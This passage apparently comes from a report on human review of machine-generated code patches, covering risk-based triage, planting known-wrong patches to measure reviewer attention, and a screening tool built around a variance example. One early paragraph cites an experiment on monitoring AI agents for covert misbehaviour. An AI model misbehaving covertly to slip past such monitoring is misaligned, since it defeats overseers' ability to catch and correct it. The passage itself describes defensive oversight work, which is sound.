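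### Sorting by risk and planting wrong patches

Sorting changes by risk, as Meta's RADAR does on a large scale, gives reviewers more time for the risky ones, but mistakes in the low-risk group may go unnoticed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on catching covert misbehaviour by AI agents. In that experiment, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, sending only selected cases to people caught about 15% more of the bad ones than spreading the same human effort over all cases.

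Even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 10,000 of every million harmless actions, which could overwhelm reviewers. The book recommends that people also check a sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many problems the filter misses.

A team could measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally planting a patch it knows is wrong. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* proposes a similar test for AI reviewers, but none of the studies here tried it with people reviewing patches. Reviewers would get immediate feedback, which they seldom get on real patches, and would keep seeing wrong patches even as tools improved.

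Planting wrong patches takes time and gives imprecise results for any one person. If a reviewer caught 10 of 20 planted patches, their true catch rate could reasonably be from 30% to 70%. At the pace of the students in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment, those 20 reviews would take nearly eight hours. A team would get a better estimate by pooling its reviewers' results. The team should tell reviewers about the practice, block planted patches from merging, and use real patches that are plausible but wrong, because people might learn to recognise artificial ones.

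### A screen for the Math41 patches

Suppose a tool has the three Math41 patches described at the start. It looks for inputs on which they disagree and finds the list 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 100, each with a weight of 1. The table shows the variance of three slices of that list, calculated with the usual sample formula, which divides by the total weight minus one.

| Slice | Faulty program | Loop patch | `length == 5` patch | Odd-length patch |
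|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five numbers | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First three numbers | 1.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| First number only | 0 | 0 | Not computed | 0 |

For the first five numbers, the squared distances from the average add up to 40. The correct program divides this by 4 and gets 10. The faulty one counts all six weights, so it divides by 5 and gets 8.

Before the developer sees any patches, the screen shows the question "Should the variance of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 be zero?" with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". The developer can answer without calculating the variance, because numbers that differ can't have a variance of zero. Answering "no" counts against both wrong patches.

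The tool then displays the three patches beside the table of results. It marks the two that conflict with the developer's answer but doesn't remove them, in case the answer was a mistake. The developer can also undo a single answer, whereas InPaFer's users had to reset them all. The tool shows no confidence percentage and recommends no patch. Buttons for "none of these" and "I can't tell" appear below the patches. The tool shows who or what made the patch only after the developer has chosen.

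| Feature | Support |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question about behaviour | Experiments with TiCoder and InPaFer |
| Question before the patches appear | Experiment on meals; separate effect untested on patches |
| Results side by side | Experiment with iFix, where every list held a correct patch |
| No more than five patches | Survey of developers' preferences |
| Marking patches instead of removing them | Untested |
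| No recommended patch, random order for ties | Untested |
| "None of these" and "I can't tell" | Untested as a separate feature |
| Label after the choice | Untested against an earlier label |
| Occasional planted patches | Untested on people reviewing patches |

If the developer chooses "none of these", the tool opens the faulty code and keeps the five-number example as a failing test. If they choose the loop patch, the tool adds the example to the project's test suite, as TiCoder does with the tests its users approve. Any later patch that returns zero for those five numbers will fail that test before it reaches a reviewer.
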